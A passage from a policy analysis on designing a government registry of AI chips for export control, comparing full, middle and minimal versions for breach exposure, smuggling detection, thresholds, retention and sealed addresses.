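The list of sites has only 100 entries, though, and an intruder could photograph them all on a screen in a few minutes. Site entries therefore need a much lower limit. At five a day, copying region A's 38 sites would take eight days, and in that time someone might notice an account opening five unrelated sites every day. An intruder with eight stolen accounts could copy all 38 in one day.

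Some officials need to check every record at once, and the system can answer their questions without showing them the records. An analyst with 130 suspicious buildings could enter the coordinates of each and learn only whether it was a declared site. The system would have to limit the number of questions, because an intruder could otherwise try every point on a map. With that limit, he could learn only about buildings he had already found.

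An official checking a company could likewise ask whether its total is over the legal limit and get a yes or no. The limit must be fixed in advance, because users who could choose the number would need only ten questions to narrow a total between zero and a million H100e to a range of about 1,000.

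## How the five choices work in combination

Separate compartments limit how much of the registry one stolen key exposes, but what the exposed records reveal depends on the other four choices. Some of these choices also weaken each other, so a designer has to test them together.

### Three versions of the model registry

Three approaches cover most of the range of ways an authority could record the imaginary country's 100 large sites and 2,000 small holders.

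- The full version has an entry for every holder, with its exact address. It keeps ten years of moves and monthly location checks, all in one database.
- The middle version covers owners with at least 1,000 H100e. It records their region, and they must give the address on request. It keeps two years of moves and no routine checks. A name office has the owners' names, and a location office has coded entries in five regional compartments.
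- The minimal version covers owners with at least 10,000 H100e and records only the country. It keeps 90 days of moves. It has the same two offices, but with no regions to divide by, the location office has a single compartment for the whole country.

All three versions record serial numbers and the capacity each customer rents. In the table, an intrusion is a break-in at one store, and the thief picks the stores that yield the most. The figures are calculated from the model registry and the earlier examples, and the grades in italics are judgments.

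| | Full | Middle | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 2,100 | 100 | 20 |
| Chips listed | 1,050,000 | 1,000,000 | 840,000 |
| One intrusion | Every name, address and serial number, and ten years of history | Region A's 38 coded entries, with 450,000 serial numbers | All 20 coded entries, with 840,000 serial numbers |
| Two intrusions | Nothing more | The names of region A's 38 owners | The names of all 20 owners |
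| Protection in a breach | *Poor* | *Good after one intrusion, fair after two* | *Good after one intrusion, fair after two* |
| Noticing missing chips | 59 checks per site, address on file: *good* | The same 59 checks, once the holder gives the address: *fair* | Pings show the country, but inspectors have no address: *poor* |
| Finding undeclared clusters | 30 buildings to investigate: *good* | 118, or 30 once every operator gives its address: *fair* | 118, of which 110 have no entry: *poor* |
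| Checking a limit: one company rents 400 chips at each of two linked 2,000-chip sites | Both rentals on file: *good* | Both on file under codes: *fair* | Neither on file: *poor* |
| Proving a case: first shipment still on file when prosecutors bring charges | 5 of 5 US cases: *good* | 3 of 5: *fair* | 0 of 5: *poor* |

After two intrusions, the minimal version exposes more capacity than the middle one, because its location office has only one compartment. Much of that information is already public, though. Under the minimal version, if maps show 12 of the 20 owners' sites, the thief learns of eight new ones, with 120,000 H100e. Under the middle version, if maps show both of region A's largest sites and three of its six mid-sized ones, the thief learns of 33 new sites, with 105,000 H100e. The capacities are similar, but the 33 sites would be much more useful to a burglar. The middle version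 doesn't give their addresses, but a thief who knows a company's name and region can usually find its data center.

Analysts picked out 130 buildings from satellite photographs, and public maps identify 12 of them, which leaves the 118. In the middle version, 88 of the 118 are declared sites, which their operators can identify by giving the addresses. In the minimal version, only eight are declared, and an official who visits one of the others may find a data center that does not have to be registered.

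Both reduced versions leave out the 2,000 small holders, which matters because C4ADS lists university purchases among the routes by which restricted chips still reach China. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers' shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. A shell company that received 9,000 chips would appear in the middle version but not in the minimal one.

The minimal version's coarse locations look better if the authority only needs to know which country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Chip Security Act, wants any exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. For that purpose, the authority loses almost nothing by recording only the country. It loses much more from the threshold, because 210,000 chips would have no entry to compare with a ping.

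### Small regions and separated names

Keeping names apart from locations can fail to hide owners in a small region. A thief who opens region C's compartment can name the owners of its two largest sites from press reports, and those sites have 165,000 of the region's 173,000 H100e. Region A's compartment covers more chips, but a thief who mainly wants names would do better with C's.

Merging regions B and C would fix this. The two largest sites would look alike in the registry, as would the four mid-sized ones, and every entry in the country would have at least two possible owners. But the merged compartment would be bigger. A thief who opened it and region A's compartment would get entries covering 850,000 H100e, compared with 677,000 from A and B before the merger.

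The authority faces the same conflict if it splits region A to limit the loss from one break-in. Suppose it splits the region into east and west, with one 150,000-chip site in each half. Anyone who knows which company built in the east can then name the owner of the eastern site. A thief could name with certainty the owners of 62 percent of capacity, up from 32 percent. The authority could avoid this by dividing region A's entries between two compartments regardless of geography and labeling both "A", but inspectors there would then need both keys.

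### Thresholds that empty a region

In a registry that stores only regional totals, small sites help to hide the large ones, so a threshold that removes small sites weakens that protection. The p-percent rule, which tests whether one company could work out another's size from a total, measures how much protection is lost.

| Region | Everyone but the two largest, as a share of the largest: no small sites removed | With a threshold of 10,000 H100e |
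|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 60% |
| B | 41% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 0% |
| D | 467% | 200% |
| E | 133% | 0% |

Region E passes the test comfortably until the threshold removes its ten small sites. That leaves two owners, and each can subtract its own chips from the total to learn the other's exact number. With a threshold of 100,000, regions B and C would have one holder each, so the total would be that holder's chip count, and even an outsider with no chips could read it.

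A registry with a higher threshold therefore needs larger regions, which is a reason for the minimal version to record only the country. Nationally, the 18 owners other than the two largest together have 3.6 times as many chips as the largest. A country with two big data centers would have region E's problem at the national level, no matter how coarse its records were.

### Addresses on request

Coded entries and addresses on request also work badly together. If the government had the addresses, officials could look up the holder behind a code without alerting them. When holders give addresses only on request, the government has no address to look up, so the location office has to ask the name office to identify the holder or to forward the question. Either way, the holder learns that someone is asking.

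One repair is a sealed address. When a company registers, it encrypts its address with a key belonging to the official who decides whether to open codes, and who works for neither office. The location office stores the encrypted address but can't read it. If a site's chips stop responding, the official can unseal that one address without contacting the company, so officials can find the building even if the company has vanished. But the official's key becomes a valuable target, and a company can seal a false address as easily as it can file one.

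The operator's answer matters more when the registry keeps a short history. Suppose an investigator wants to know where a company kept its chips three years ago. The full version still has that record, but the middle version deleted even the region a year ago, so only the company still knows. In two of the five US cases, the earliest shipments were three years old when prosecutors brought charges. In the minimal version, the investigator would have the same problem after three months.

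The duty to give an address on request should therefore cover past addresses, and holders should have to keep records of them for five years, the usual time limit for bringing charges. Companies file cryptographic commitments, which are scrambled outputs that fix their addresses in advance. These can stop a company from inventing an old address, but only if the registry still has them. A commitment made with the common SHA-256 formula is only 32 bytes, so the authority can delete a record's region and quantity on schedule and keep the commitment.

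### Copies outside the registry

A full copy kept anywhere else cancels the protection of all five choices. Suppose again that each store has an independent 5 percent chance of a break-in each year. Thieves then have a one in 400 chance of breaking into both the name office and region A's compartment in the same year. If a contractor keeps a complete copy to test new software, and it is as easy to break into as the other stores, the chance that someone steals region A's names and entries rises to about one in 20. The same theft would expose the other four regions.

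Backups and the manufacturer's own records, such as those in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, can have the same effect. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get the service's data outside audits. If BIS copied all of it, a 90-day retention limit on the registry would achieve little, because the service keeps data for a year by default.

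The authority can write its retention period and its ban on combining names with locations into the contracts of everyone who handles the whole registry. It can't do the same for exporters, who must keep their sales records for five years. Those records are less dangerous because an exporter knows only its own sales, though a very large distributor's records might cover much of a small country's registry.

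### Varying the detail by risk

An authority can choose different versions for different holders. The U.S. House of Representatives text of June 2026 lets the Secretary of Commerce require chip security mechanisms that "vary by geographical region and by party", depending partly on the risk of diversion. This permission doesn't cover the optional record, but the mechanism largely determines what a record can contain, since an audit yields an address and a ping yields only an area. A US-headquartered company that instead relies on periodic statements must certify that it has continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.

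Pings can't supply the exact records. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. An exact address has to come from the holder or from someone who visits. A workable set of rules might look like this:

1. A new company or reseller files its exact address when it registers.
2. After three clean inspections, the registry replaces the address with a region and a sealed address.
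3. If a location check fails, the holder has ten days to explain or repair the fault. The authority then gets the exact address and sends an inspector.
4. If there is evidence of tampering, the authority gets the address at once.
5. After a clean visit, the entry returns to the region, and the authority deletes the address from the live system and lets it expire from the backups.

The numbers of inspections and days are judgment calls, but the third and fourth rules are consistent with the bill. The bill lets the Secretary require reports of failed checks and tampering, and the reporting rule must account for a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

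Suppose that the model registry holds exact addresses for ten new companies and three holders with failed checks, each with 2,000 chips. It also holds exact addresses for the 12 sites on public maps, which reveals little. A thief who stole every exact address would learn 13 that were not already public, covering 26,000 H100e. If the registry recorded all 100 addresses, the thief would learn 88 non-public ones. Analysts could cross 25 buildings off their list of 130, compared with 12 using public maps alone and 100 if the registry recorded every address.

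These rules also concentrate visits where they are most useful. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers on-site inspections best suited to high-risk exports because they are effective but slow and costly. An exact address is less useful to an authority that has nobody to send there, and BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

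BIS already varies its demands by country and by company. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires licenses for chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries but excludes buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States, subject to reporting by the exporter. The Secretary may designate more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the rule risked "vilifying an entire region" and that his company's honest, vetted customers in Malaysia now faced another layer of compliance.

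His complaint is a reason to base the level of detail on a company's own inspection record. The location of its headquarters is a poor substitute, since the defendants in the Supermicro case worked for or with an American company. BIS has tied trust to evidence before. Burga describes how foreign data center companies had to be able to show that chips had not left the approved country to hold a trusted status called the National Validated End User authorization. That status was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded.

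### When a switch reveals suspicion

The main objection to varying the detail is that asking for an exact address may tell a smuggler that officials have noticed something. A thief who copied the registry could also treat the precise entries as a list of suspects. American investigators have sometimes avoided alerting smugglers by working covertly. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. A registry can't collect new details covertly if its rules make holders file them.

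Random requests would partly hide which holders are under suspicion. Suppose five of the 100 holders fail a check in a year and the authority also asks 15 of the other 95 for their addresses. A thief would then find 20 precise entries and couldn't tell which five had failed. A smuggler who put the chance that officials were suspicious at 10 percent should raise it to about 41 percent on receiving a request. Without the random requests, the smuggler would be certain. But the authority would hold 15 more exact addresses than it needed, and anyone who knew about the failed checks could still pick out the five.

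Sealed addresses do better on both counts. The official who holds the key can open the address without asking the company, and investigators can keep it in their case file while the registry entry still shows only a region. The company will still learn that it is under suspicion when the inspector arrives, but by then it will be too late to move a few hundred servers. The investigators' files would contain the name and exact address of every company under suspicion, so they would need at least as much protection as the registry.
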